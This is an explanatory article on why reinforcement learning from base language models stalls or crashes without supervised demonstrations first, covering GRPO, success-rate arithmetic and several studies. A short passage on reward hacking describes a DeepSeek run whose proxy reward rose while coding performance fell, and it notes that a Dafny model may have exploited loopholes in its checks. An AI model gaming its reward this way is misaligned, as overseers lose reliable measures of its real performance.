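# Why reinforcement learning from a base model sometimes collapses without demonstrations first

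## What direct reinforcement learning and a warm start are, and what counts as collapse

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from the text before it. Developers build one in stages, and the first, pretraining, takes most of the computing power. The network starts with random settings and learns to predict the next token over trillions of tokens of text, mostly from the web. A model that has only been pretrained is called a base model. It has learned a great deal about the world, but Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024) point out in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* that its training fits it to continue text, not to follow a user's instructions. For example, a base model given an exam question may answer it or write another exam question.

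Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the usual next step after pretraining. Developers collect demonstrations, which are worked examples of a task, and train the model to reproduce them token by token. The demonstrator, or teacher, may be a person or another model. SFT uses the same objective as pretraining and changes only the text the model trains on.

Reinforcement learning (RL) needs no worked examples. The model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. One complete attempt, including any tool calls, is called a rollout. In mathematics and programming, a checker can automatically give each attempt a 1 or a 0 by comparing the final answer with a reference answer or running the code against tests. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

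Wang and colleagues write all of these methods as one formula. Each token in the training text makes the model more or less likely to produce that token again, and a coefficient sets the direction and strength of the change. In pretraining and SFT, the coefficient is 1 for every token. In RL, it depends on the score, and the model itself generates the text. Much of the dispute over warm starts comes from this difference in the text's source. SFT can directly teach a model to write something it would never have produced on its own, whereas RL can only change the probability of text the model already produces at least occasionally.

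A developer with a base model and a set of checkable problems can take two routes. Direct RL, also called "zero RL", starts reinforcement learning on the base model with no SFT in between, as *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) defines it. The best-known example is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The other route adds a warm start, a round of SFT on demonstrations before RL. DeepSeek used a warm start for the model it intended people to use. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the direct run had worked, but its output was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so the company fine-tuned on a few thousand conversational examples before running RL again. *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) surveys RL for agents that search the web over many steps, and about half of the papers it tabulates skipped the warm start.

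### How GRPO turns scores into updates

Most of the runs at issue use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) or a close variant. For each problem the model writes a group of rollouts, 16 of them in DeepSeek's case, and the checker scores each one. GRPO then gives each rollout an advantage, which measures how much better or worse it did than its group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

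If four rollouts earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The correct rollout gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.43, or about 1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.43, or about −0.58. The update raises the probability of every token in the correct rollout and lowers the probability of every token in the other three. All tokens in the correct rollout share the same advantage, so the key step gets no more credit than the others.

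The division makes rare successes count for more. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) states that a correct rollout's advantage grows with √((1 − p)/p), where p is the success rate. If one rollout in 16 succeeds, its advantage is about 3.87. Some researchers leave out the division, which lowers that advantage to 0.94.

If all four attempts get a reward of 0, the mean is also 0, so every advantage is 0. (Implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero.) The model then learns nothing from the group, even if one attempt was a single slip away from the answer and the other three were gibberish. The same thing happens if all four rewards are 1. How often a problem yields a group with mixed rewards depends on the model's success rate and the size of the group.

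Clipping and a KL penalty keep the updates small. Clipping compares each token's current probability with its probability when the model wrote the rollout. Once the ratio passes a set limit in the direction the advantage favours, that token stops contributing to the update. *DeepSeek-R1* describes a trade-off in which a tight limit discards the signal from many tokens and a loose one can make training unstable. The KL penalty subtracts from the objective an amount that grows as the model's output probabilities drift from those of a reference model, normally the starting checkpoint. DeepSeek used a weight of only 0.001 for its direct run and replaced the reference with the latest model every 400 steps. Many later researchers set the weight to zero.

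An all-zero group provides no reward signal to learn from, but the KL penalty can still change the model slightly. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports a test on 190 mathematics problems that a small model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, had either solved every time or failed every time in 512 attempts. The advantages vanished and the KL term dominated the update, so the model still changed, but only because of the penalty tying it to the reference model.

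Entropy measures how spread out the model's next-token choices are. It is zero when the model always picks the same token and high when many tokens are about equally likely, and researchers use it as a rough gauge of exploration. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. A problem that a model solves one time in 20 has a pass@1 of 5% and, if the attempts are independent, a pass@64 of about 96%. Real gaps are smaller but still large. For example, *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026) reports an average pass@1 of 18.47% and pass@64 of 51.39% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on four mathematics benchmarks. The gap consists of problems the model can solve but usually does not, and those are the problems where RL has correct answers to reinforce.

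### Three failures under one name

The literature uses "collapse" for several different events. He, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization*, use it for the case just worked through, in which all rewards in a group are equal. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) uses "entropy collapse" for a narrowing of the model's choices. The two can occur together, because a model that writes nearly the same answer every time gets nearly the same reward. The second paper reports that 85% of groups had no gradient at the worst point of training. Both events are distinct from the failure of a whole run, which can happen in three ways, each with a different pattern in the training logs.

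| Failure | Training reward | Independent test of the task | Entropy | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stall | Flat, at or near zero | Flat | Stays near its starting value | Quiet |
| Crash | Rises or holds, then falls sharply | Falls too | Often leaves its earlier range, downward or upward | Often erratic around the fall |
| Reward exploitation | Keeps rising | Flat or falling | No fixed pattern | Looks healthy |

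A stall is a run that never improves because almost no rollout earns reward. *How Fast Should a Model Commit to Supervision?* (Lin and Ie, 2026) reports a clear example. Lin and Ie ran GRPO on three models (Qwen 3 at 0.6 and 8 billion parameters, and Gemma 4 E4B) and three question-answering benchmarks, giving the models only the question, with no description of the task or the answer format. All nine combinations of model and benchmark scored exactly zero after training. When the prompt explained the task and the format, the smallest model's single-attempt accuracy rose from 9.8% to 17.6% on FinQA, which asks about financial tables, and from 18.3% to 48.5% on HotPotQA, which asks questions that need several facts. These were not raw base models, since Lin and Ie ran them in a chat format with the thinking mode switched on.

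A stall does not prove that the model lacks the skill. In Lin and Ie's prompted runs, the strictest reward required the closing string of the answer to match the reference exactly, including whitespace. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen model never earned that reward during training, yet the same model, in effect untrained, answered 34.9% of the HotPotQA questions correctly under a more lenient check. A stall is also not always permanent, so "never improves" means only that the run did not improve within its training budget. With the smallest model and the learning rate cut to a fifth, 260 of 282 training steps on HotPotQA had no gradient at all, and the run ended within a point of where it began. At the normal rate, the same set-up was improving sharply by step 100.

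Stalls are easy to miss because, as He and colleagues observe, loss and accuracy curves look stable while the updates do nothing. This is partly because GRPO's advantages add up to zero within each group. Until the model is updated from the version that generated the rollouts, the reported policy loss is therefore about zero whether or not the group is useful. He and colleagues propose plotting the share of groups whose rewards are all equal. In their GRPO runs on Qwen2.5 models, this share was 28–45%, and across 245 configurations its early value accounted for about 62% of the variance in final accuracy. That correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because the configurations also differed in model size and problem difficulty, which themselves affect final accuracy. The measure also counts groups in which every answer is correct, so a high value late in training may only mean that the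 model has mastered its problems.

A crash is a run whose reward rises or holds steady and then falls sharply. *InftyThink+* (2026), a paper on very long chains of reasoning, compares RL with and without a warm start. With a warm start, reward climbed steadily, loss fell smoothly, and entropy stayed low and stable. Accuracy in the run without one rose during the first half of training and then dropped steeply, most of all on the two hardest mathematics tests, so direct RL would have looked successful if that run had been stopped halfway.

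Whether a run crashes can also depend on the random seed. Lin and Ie repeated their prompted GRPO runs with three seeds. On FinQA, one seed fell from 32.3% to 3.7% at its final evaluation while the other two were still improving. On MuSiQue, a third benchmark, one seed dropped from 23.2% to 8.3% and then recovered. Comparing one crashed run with one healthy run is therefore weak evidence about warm starts, and many published comparisons consist of little more. Response length and gradient size are also worth monitoring. When runs using Lin and Ie's proposed alternative to GRPO crashed, responses ran to the length limit, and where they had logged the gradient, it spiked first.

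The third failure is reward exploitation, or reward hacking, in which the proxy reward rises but the true reward does not. The proxy reward is what the training process measures, and the true reward is whether the model really did the task. *DeepSeek-R1* reports an example from training against a learned model of helpfulness, not from the direct run. The reward went up while performance on Codeforces programming problems went down. DeepSeek had kept learned reward models out of its reasoning training to avoid reward hacking. The reward curve does not distinguish such a run from a successful one, and the loss and entropy curves are no more reliable, so detecting the problem requires a separate measurement of task performance.

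Papers use "collapse" for more than one of these failures. *Reinforcement Learning-based Semi-supervised Knowledge Distillation with LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) applies "model collapse" both to the outcome of reward hacking, where the model gave little or no response and no reasoning, and to runs with constant zero reward. Attempts to fix the reward hacking sometimes led to the zero-reward runs. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) trains models to agree with the majority of their own answers and defines collapse as the step at which the accuracy of that reward falls below 1%. It uses this step as a measure for comparing seven models, and those that collapsed later also gained more from ordinary RL with true answers.

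*When and Why Does Unsupervised RL Succeed in Mathematical Reasoning?* (2026) counts a run as a complete collapse only if performance declines from the start. If performance improves first, the researchers stop the run at its peak and test that checkpoint. By this rule, the run without a warm start in *InftyThink+* would not be a complete collapse. Readers cannot compare how often direct RL "collapses" across papers without knowing which event each paper counted.

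### Two traps in wording

Most papers call the warm start a "cold start", following *DeepSeek-R1*, which uses "cold-start data" to mean the demonstrations for the first SFT stage. Li and colleagues define the term the same way. A run "without cold start" is therefore direct RL. Lin and Ie use the phrase for nearly the opposite, a model whose initial chance of success is close to zero. So a report that GRPO fails "at cold start" and another that it fails "without cold start" may describe the same thing.

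Loose use of the term "base model" is a bigger problem, because it affects what an experiment shows. Many authors use the term for whatever checkpoint they started from. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) uses Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct "as the base model", and *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* also calls Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct a base model. Even *DeepSeek-R1*, which uses the term carefully for its own direct run, lists Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct in a column of base models. "Instruct" in a name means that the developer has already trained the model with SFT, and often with RL too.

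The survey by Li and colleagues shows how this distorts the record. Its table marks a run as having no cold start if the researchers themselves did no SFT before RL. Some of these runs began from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and others from QwQ-32B, a finished reasoning model, so other developers had already trained the models on plenty of demonstrations. An ablation that starts from an instruct model tests whether more demonstrations help. If the run without the extra demonstrations succeeds, that does not show that a model can do without any, and if it fails, a lack of demonstrations cannot be the whole explanation.

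Even genuine base models are not free of demonstrations. *OctoThinker* (2025) notes that mixing instruction data into earlier stages of training has become common. *SimpleRL-Zoo* warns that the Qwen2.5 base models, which most early work on direct RL used, already follow instructions because their pretraining included so much synthetic text. *Right Question is Already Half the Answer* (2025) suggests that this is why its RL runs could start directly from Qwen2.5 base models, while Llama 3 base models needed SFT first. It suspects that the Qwen2.5 pretraining text included question-and-answer pairs written by an earlier instruction-tuned Qwen model. This explanation is plausible, but the paper does not test it. The paper's method also trains without answer labels and depends on a model giving consistent answers, which the Llama models did not do, so they might have fared better with a checker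 and true answers. In practice, the two routes differ in whether a distinct SFT stage comes before RL, and models on either route vary in how much demonstration-like text they have already absorbed.

Researchers hold three main views on why direct RL fails or succeeds. The first is that a base model succeeds so rarely that GRPO has almost nothing to reinforce, and that demonstrations help by raising the success rate. The second attributes the failure to the training procedure, such as its clipping, normalisation and learning rate, and holds that a better procedure would let the same base model learn without a warm start. The third is that demonstrations have a drawback, because they tie the model to its demonstrator's way of working and so limit what reinforcement learning can find.

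## The view that a base model earns too little reward to learn from

The low-reward view rests on the principle that RL can only amplify behaviours that appear in successful attempts, as Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) state in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*. If demonstrations matter because they make successful attempts common enough to sample, then direct RL should fail where success is very rare at the start, and anything else that raises the success rate should work as well as demonstrations do.

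The mathematical case is firmest for best-of-N sampling, a simpler procedure than RL. It draws N answers from a model and keeps the one with the highest reward. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves that best-of-N succeeds if and only if the model has good coverage, meaning that it gives good answers enough probability for N draws to find them. The paper measures the shortfall against a reference source of good answers, as the share of the reference's answers that the model is at least N times less likely to write than the reference is. For GRPO, it says only that researchers think some form of coverage is necessary. Unlike best-of-N, RL changes the model, so success on one problem can raise the chance of success on another.

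### How often a group carries a signal

Suppose a model solves a problem with probability p, and GRPO samples G independent rollouts with rewards of 1 or 0. The group is useful only if its rewards differ. All the rollouts succeed with probability p^G and all of them fail with probability (1 − p)^G, so

chance of a useful group = 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

The strength of the signal depends on how much the rewards vary within the group. If m is the fraction of rollouts that succeed, the variance of the group's rewards is m(1 − m), or m − m². Across many groups, m averages p, and m² averages p² + p(1 − p)/G. Subtracting one from the other gives

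expected reward variance within a group = p(1 − p)(G − 1)/G

*SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* proves both formulas. It also shows that, without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, the expected squared size of the update is at most a constant times this variance. The update therefore shrinks towards zero as p approaches 0 or 1.

Suppose a base model writes its answer in the required format 5% of the time and gets the answer right 20% of the time. If the two are independent and the checker requires both, the success rate p is 1%. With 16 rollouts per group, about 15% of groups are useful and the expected variance is 0.009. A short warm start that raises valid formatting to 95% but teaches no mathematics would raise p to 19%. About 97% of groups would then be useful and the expected variance would be 0.144, so RL could learn from nearly every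 problem.

| Success rate | Useful groups, 8 rollouts | Useful groups, 16 rollouts | Useful groups, 32 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 1.6% | 3.2% |
| 1% | 7.7% | 15% | 28% |
| 5% | 34% | 56% | 81% |
| 19% | 81% | 97% | 99.9% |

*SFT Overtraining* also gives the success rate at which half of all groups become useful. It is 8.3% for groups of 8, 4.2% for groups of 16 and 2.1% for groups of 32. Doubling the group size roughly halves the required success rate but doubles the compute needed for sampling.

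Tasks with many steps make the problem much worse. If an agent must make ten tool calls and gets each one right half the time, it completes all ten with probability 0.5^10, or about 0.1%. Only about one in 64 groups of 16 attempts is useful. If the agent gets each call right 95% of the time, the completion rate rises to 60%, and almost every group is useful. This calculation assumes errors are independent. A model that either knows the call format or does not will tend to get all ten calls right or all ten wrong, so its completion rate would be well above 0.1%.

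An average success rate can also mislead in the other direction. If a model solves every problem 1% of the time, 15% of its groups are useful. A model that solves one problem in 20 about 20% of the time, and never solves the rest, has the same average, but only about 5% of its groups are useful.

The formulas describe a single moment in training, and p can change. In the formatting example, every rewarded rollout has a valid format, so each update makes valid formatting more likely and the next success comes sooner. A model that starts at 1% may therefore learn slowly at first but not stall permanently. If p starts at exactly zero, there are no rewarded rollouts to begin this process.

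SFT does not have this difficulty. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares its objective with that of RL. Plain RL maximises p, the success rate. Maximum likelihood, the principle behind SFT, would maximise the logarithm of p, whose gradient is the gradient of p divided by p. A problem with a 1% success rate therefore gets 100 times as much weight as it does in plain RL. GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation, gives it about 10 times as much. The paper proposes dividing by the group's success rate instead, which approaches the maximum-likelihood weighting as the number of rollouts grows. In an image-classification test, this method came close to ordinary supervised training, while plain RL made little progress from a low starting success rate. No weighting helps if every rollout fails, so for a separate experiment on mazes, the researchers first gave their model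 a brief supervised phase to keep its success rate from starting at zero.

### Getting past zero without demonstrations

In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) studied a task on which their model earned no reward. The model reads a list of connections in a star-shaped graph and must give the path from the centre to a named endpoint. In the hard version, the graph has ten branches, each ten nodes long. They started training from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which is not a base model.

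Prakash and Buvanesh tried a variant of GRPO and three methods that other researchers had designed for sparse rewards or hard problems:

- VinePPO improves credit assignment. It scores each reasoning step by how much the step changes the success rate of fresh rollouts that continue from that point.
- Progress Rewards adds a denser reward. It also scores steps by continuing from them, but a second model, called the prover, writes the continuations.
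- Best-of-N-aware fine-tuning encourages diversity by aiming for at least one success among several attempts.

All four methods finished with zero success on the hard graphs, even though Prakash and Buvanesh ran the two step-scoring methods about five times as long as the others. On small graphs with three branches of three nodes, where the model began with about 20% success, all four succeeded.

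The supposedly dense rewards were sparse here because they depended on eventually reaching the right answer. If no continuation succeeds, every step scores zero. Prakash and Buvanesh then tried stronger provers, which could solve about 65% and 85% of the hard graphs. These gave a non-zero score to roughly half of the steps or more, but this was not enough for the model to learn anything useful, and it often filled its responses with repeated characters or words. Prakash and Buvanesh suspect that the provers were too different from the model being trained.

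Adding some easier problems worked, with no change to the algorithm. When half of the training graphs had five branches of five nodes, the model learned to solve the hard graphs too. Other easy graphs did not help. With two branches of five nodes, the model learned to explore two branches and then commit to an answer. With five branches of two nodes, it could look the answer up in the list. In both cases the training reward levelled off near 0.5, because the model solved only the easy half. A mixture of all the sizes worked, so a developer does not need to know in advance which size will transfer.

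Demonstrations were therefore not necessary for this task. In a blog post on the same experiments, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) report that SFT on successful solutions from a stronger model also helped, but warn that it biases the later RL towards the solutions in the dataset. Both remedies worked despite being so different, which supports the view that the main obstacle was the absence of any success. However, the evidence comes from one puzzle and one small model, which had already seen demonstrations of other tasks during its instruction tuning. The remedy without demonstrations also requires easier versions of the task that the model can sometimes solve. These exist for a puzzle of adjustable size but may not exist for many real tasks.

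The experiment also does not rule out all dense rewards, since some give credit for a partly correct result. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) reports GRPO runs that trained a small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, to answer questions with a search tool. Without any demonstrations from a larger model, its average exact-match score on seven benchmarks rose from 9.2% to between 27.1% and 30.7%, depending on the reward. The reward that counted only exact matches did worst with every random seed, even on exact-match score, while rewards that gave credit for partial overlap with the right answer did better. The researchers suggest that partial credit creates more variation within each group, but did not establish this.

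With a staged reward, the average reward can rise from an even lower start. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes a model that learned to write code in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The reward gave separate credit for stages of building and verifying the program. The average reward on validation problems rose from 0.022 before RL to 0.581 at step 430. The researchers caution that some of this rise could come from writing valid syntax or exploiting loopholes in the checks, so it does not prove that the model became better at verification. The rise does show that training need not stall when the average reward starts near zero. The video-generation project Wan-R1 also began with near-zero success.

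A model can also earn too little reward to learn from on individual problems in a run that is otherwise working. Tang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Not Step Into the Same River Twice*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen3-8B-Base on about 46,000 mathematics problems, with eight rollouts per problem. With plain GRPO, the number of problems that the smaller model failed on every rollout stopped falling after about 150 steps. Eight more tries at each failed problem did little to help, with average accuracy on six benchmarks rising from 34.8% to 36.5% for the smaller model and falling from 44.0% to 41.7% for the larger one.

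Tang and colleagues then listed the model's own wrong answers in the prompt for its extra tries, told it to avoid them, and trained it on any solution that passed. Average accuracy was 39.6% for the smaller model and 49.0% for the larger. With an added term to keep entropy up, this method beat LUFFY, which trains on solutions from stronger models, by 2.9 and 2.4 points. The method required a checker to identify wrong answers, but no demonstrations. It suits problems with short answers, where ruling out a few wrong ones narrows the choice. Tang and colleagues say that coding or tool use would require a modified version.

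### What the demonstrations need to contain

Gandhi and colleagues found two models that began at the same success rate but improved by different amounts, which suggests that the starting success rate is not all that matters. They used Countdown, a game in which the player reaches a target number by combining other numbers with arithmetic. Given 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

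They ran direct RL on the base models Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B for 250 steps, using PPO with four rollouts per problem. PPO uses a second network to estimate the expected reward instead of comparing rollouts within a group, so the useful-group formula does not apply exactly. However, PPO also has no success to reinforce when every attempt fails. Both models began with similarly low accuracy. Around step 30, Qwen's responses became much longer and its accuracy started to climb, finishing at about 60%. Llama also improved, but it levelled off much earlier and reached about 30%.

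Gandhi and colleagues traced the difference to how the models went about the problems. They counted four behaviours in the responses: checking results (verification), abandoning a failing approach (backtracking), setting subgoals, and working backwards from the target. Qwen showed all four more often than Llama before any RL. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B still did little backtracking, so size alone did not close the gap.

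Gandhi and colleagues then tested whether demonstrations could supply the missing behaviours. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from Anthropic, write sets of Countdown solutions that displayed chosen behaviours, and they fine-tuned the base models on 1,000 examples from each set before RL. They call this warm start "priming". Llama improved substantially and matched Qwen's progress when its examples included backtracking, either alone or with another behaviour such as verification. When the examples contained all four behaviours, RL strengthened backtracking and verification while the other two declined.

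Longer responses did not explain the gain. One control used examples with an empty reasoning section, and another filled that section with placeholder tokens to match the length of real reasoning. After priming on either set, Llama reached only about 30–35%, roughly the same as with no priming. The empty examples harmed Qwen, which stopped exploring the useful behaviours.

Gandhi and colleagues also trained Llama on examples that displayed all four behaviours but contained only wrong solutions, and it did just as well after RL as it had with correct ones. This counts against the simplest version of the low-reward view, because the examples never showed the model a correct solution. They could still have made success during RL more likely by teaching Llama a way of searching, since a model that tries several combinations and checks each one will reach the target more often than a model that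 commits to its first idea.

Priming used Countdown problems, so its benefits might have been specific to that game. To test this, Gandhi and colleagues tried continued pretraining on general mathematics text. They used Qwen-2.5-32B to sort documents from OpenWebMath, a collection of mathematical web pages, into those that showed the behaviours and those that mostly did not. They then used the same model to rewrite both sets as questions, thoughts and answers, with 8.3 million tokens in each set. After RL, the Llama model trained on the behaviour-rich set performed about as well as Qwen, while the one trained on the other set improved only a little.

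Since both sets had the same format and the same writer, the behaviours are the most likely cause of the difference. But a question followed by worked reasoning from another model is very close to a demonstration. The test shows only that a separate SFT stage is unnecessary if similar material appears in pretraining, so a model may still need that material. Trial and error also helps more in Countdown than in many other tasks, and Gandhi and colleagues expect the most useful behaviours to vary by task.

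### How early in pretraining reinforcement learning can work

A more direct test is to run RL at different stages of pretraining. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) pretrained a model with 1 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens and saved checkpoints along the way. From each checkpoint, they ran direct RL, SFT alone, and SFT followed by RL. The RL runs used GRPO with 32 rollouts per problem and a small bonus for correct formatting.

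Direct RL worked surprisingly early. At 4 billion tokens, it raised accuracy on GSM8K, a test of school-level word problems, from about 2% to about 18%. By 10 billion tokens, it matched SFT followed by RL when the SFT stage used one worked solution per problem. With all of the roughly 23 solutions per problem, SFT followed by RL had the best single-attempt accuracy, and SFT alone had the best pass@8 and pass@32.

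With a success rate of 2% and 32 rollouts, the formula gives a useful group almost half the time. The true share of useful groups at the start of training may have been lower, because Bansal and colleagues measured the 2% with eight worked examples in the prompt. The early result therefore fits the low-reward view, and it also shows that the success rate needed for learning is lower than people often assume.

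RL from the early checkpoints was also unreliable. Between 4 and 10 billion pretraining tokens, some random seeds failed to improve, and the companion blog post, *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026), states that the team ran four seeds on the early checkpoints and reported the best. Two seeds from the 4-billion-token checkpoint had almost identical training rewards, but only one improved substantially on GSM8K. The other reached a reward of 10% on held-out problems, all of it from the formatting bonus. Both runs started from the same model with the same success rate, so that rate cannot explain why only one learned to solve problems.

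Direct RL did less well on MATH, a set of competition problems. It raised accuracy at every checkpoint but never matched SFT followed by RL. A larger model with 4 billion parameters started and ended with higher accuracy but gained no more from RL than the smaller one. Adding 10 billion tokens of mathematics and reasoning text to the smaller model's pretraining helped much more. Direct RL then matched SFT alone and came closer to SFT followed by RL. More than a billion of the added tokens were solutions to MATH-style problems, so pretraining had once again included something like demonstrations.

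Bansal and colleagues also tested whether more rollouts could make up for rare success. Using a separate model, OLMo2 1B, they compared 5 rollouts per problem with 64 on a set of easy problems and a set of hard ones. Both settings reached similar final accuracy, but 5 rollouts took less computation, especially on the hard set.

The formula helps explain why. At a success rate of 1%, 320 rollouts contain about three successes. Splitting them into 64 groups of five produces about three useful groups, while splitting them into five groups of 64 produces between two and three. Larger groups make each problem more likely to yield a signal, but they don't reduce the number of rollouts needed to find a success. When success is rare, a developer gains more from raising the success rate than from regrouping the same number of rollouts.

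Direct RL raised pass@32 as well as pass@1 on GSM8K, so the trained model could solve some problems that the base model had failed in all 32 attempts. When RL followed SFT, pass@1 still rose but pass@32 fell slightly. Bansal and colleagues interpret the gain under direct RL as the discovery of new reasoning paths, which would contradict the claim that RL can only strengthen what a model already does. The gain is also compatible with the low-reward view, since a model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts will usually fail all 32.

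### Stalls fit the view better than crashes

Scarce reward is a good explanation for a stall. In several of Lin and Ie's runs, a clearer prompt was enough to end the stall, and easier problems, hints and partial credit have had similar effects elsewhere. In each case, the model began to earn reward it could learn from, without anyone showing it a solution.

A late crash is harder to explain by scarce reward, because reward was scarcest earlier in the run. When direct RL crashed halfway through training in *InftyThink+*, the model was succeeding more often than at the beginning, so more of its groups should have given a learning signal. Groups can also lose that signal when every rollout is correct, but this would slow learning and would not by itself make the model worse.

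Warm-started runs can collapse too. *SFT Overtraining* fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-3B-Base on 5,000 programming problems for different lengths of time, then ran GRPO with groups of eight. After 5.8 passes through the data, the model solved 18.7% of test problems on a single attempt, more than twice the 8.3% at which half of the groups are useful. In the RL run the paper describes in most detail, that model's success rate fell to 8.5% by step 50 and 2.0% by step 200. The model with only one pass of SFT started lower, at 15.1% on average, but held up far better during RL.

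The researchers blame entropy collapse, which left fewer groups with mixed rewards. They found no such crash in DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B-Base, which started RL with a success rate of 35–41% after the same kind of fine-tuning. This may explain why the Qwen model struggled to recover, but it does not fully explain the initial fall. If the test success rate is a fair guide to the training problems, about 81% of groups had mixed rewards at the start. About 15% still did at the lowest point, and the model's pass@10 later rose from 17.6% to 33.1%. Since the decline began while most groups still had mixed rewards, it was probably caused by the updates' effect on the model rather than by a shortage of reward.

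## The view that the training procedure breaks, not the starting model

The second view is based on crashes that scarce reward does not explain well. If a model begins to earn reward and then stops, it already had the ability, so the updates in between must have caused the collapse. Changing the algorithm, the reward or the choice of rollouts can also keep a run stable from the same starting model.

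In *Zero Collapse*, Kumar, Areyan Viqueira and Greenwald (2026) reproduced this kind of failure in a setting much simpler than a language model. They trained small bidding policies for a repeated auction in which bids below 5 lose, and started the bids at around 10, so every policy began by winning. In one set-up, the runs from all three random seeds improved, then fell to almost zero reward and stayed there. Kumar and colleagues explain that an update can push most bids below the threshold, and a policy that no longer wins gets almost no signal for recovering. When they limited the size of each update, the simplest algorithm they tried kept a high reward with every seed. Some runs of another algorithm, which also learned to estimate future reward, still collapsed.

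Experiments with very large language models also support this view. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) ran direct RL on a base model with a trillion parameters, which then scored 89.1% on AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from a US high-school competition. To save computing power, they tested parts of their method on a smaller base model with 104 billion parameters. One cause of crashes was numerical. Large RL systems often generate rollouts with one program and compute updates with another, and rounding differences lead the two to give the same token slightly different probabilities. With the standard calculation, this gap grew until the reward crashed within about 800 steps. Training stayed stable when the update accounted for the gap by directly comparing the two programs' probabilities for each token. Removing the KL penalty also caused a crash. The runs on the smaller model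 all began from the same weights with no demonstrations, so a difference in procedure is the most likely reason that only some of them crashed.

### Tool output, unlikely tokens and void turns

Crashes are a particular problem when a model uses tools over several turns. In *SimpleTIR*, Xue, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained models to solve mathematics problems by writing Python code, reading the code's output and continuing. Training went smoothly when the model had only one turn, but with several turns the gradient spiked repeatedly and performance collapsed.

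Xue and colleagues trace the crash to the tool output, which can look very different from the text a model saw in pretraining. Researchers normally leave this output out of the loss, so the model does not learn to predict it, but the model still has to write its next turn with the output in its context. In this unfamiliar context, its choices become more random, and it sometimes picks very low-probability tokens. Those tokens then become part of the context for the following turn, making that context even less familiar. In one rollout the paper examines, the first turn consisted of high-probability tokens, unlikely stretches appeared in the second and third turns, and the fourth was nonsense.

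Unlikely tokens can produce very large gradients in two ways. The first is through the probability ratio, which clipping is meant to limit. If a token's probability has risen from 0.01% to 0.2% since the model wrote the rollout, the ratio is 20. When the rollout has a negative advantage, clipping limits only how far the token's probability can fall, so the full ratio of 20 multiplies the gradient.

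The second is a factor in the gradient that depends on the model's probabilities at that position:

√(1 − 2P(c) + sum of P(j)² over all tokens j)

Here P(c) is the probability of the token the model picked. If the model gives one token 90% and another 10%, and picks the first, the factor is about 0.14. If it gives one token 99.9% and another 0.1%, and picks the second, the factor is about 1.41, ten times as large.

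GRPO also gives every token in a rollout the same credit, so when a rollout fails, it penalizes sensible early turns along with the nonsense at the end. Xue and colleagues argue that this drives the model back towards answering in a single turn.

SimpleTIR's remedy is to drop from the update any rollout that contains a "void turn", a turn in which the model produces neither a complete block of code nor a final answer. A void turn may contain half-finished code or repeated text, or end too early. Void turns are rare in successful rollouts.

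Starting from the Qwen2.5-7B base model, this method reached 50.5% on AIME 2024, compared with 22.1% for a text-only baseline. Xue and colleagues also tried other, less stable ways of handling the bad rollouts, for which they report the highest score within 1,000 gradient steps.

| Multi-turn training from Qwen2.5-7B | AIME 2024 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| Drop rollouts with void turns | 50.5% | 88.4% |
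| No filter | 20.8% | 73.1% |
| Ignore the least likely tokens | 23.3% | 72.8% |
| Ignore tokens with the highest ratios | 26.3% | 75.0% |
| Stop at a void turn, but keep the rollout in the update | 26.1% | 77.3% |

The filter works, but the other rows cast doubt on the explanation. If unlikely tokens cause the crash, ignoring them should help a great deal, but it barely helped. Xue and colleagues reply that the cut-off is hard to tune and that ignoring the tokens still punishes the good early turns. Punishing those turns may matter more than the size of the gradients, since the only method that succeeded removed entire failed rollouts.

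Even with the filter, direct RL scored lower than a warm-started system of the same size. With a 32-billion-parameter base model, SimpleTIR scored 59.9% on AIME 2024, while the warm-started ReTool scored 67.0%. Xue and colleagues acknowledge that a warm start improves performance significantly. But ReTool started from a model specialised in mathematics, so the demonstrations may not account for the whole gap.

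It is also uncertain how far the filter applies outside mathematics. *RTPO* (2026) objects that the filter is hard to transfer to web search, because the definition of a void turn depends on the model writing code, and that it discards a good deal of training data. *SynPlanResearch-R1* (2026) adapts the idea to search agents by instead filtering only rollouts that ran out of tokens or turns before giving an answer. It still counts their rewards when computing the group's average.

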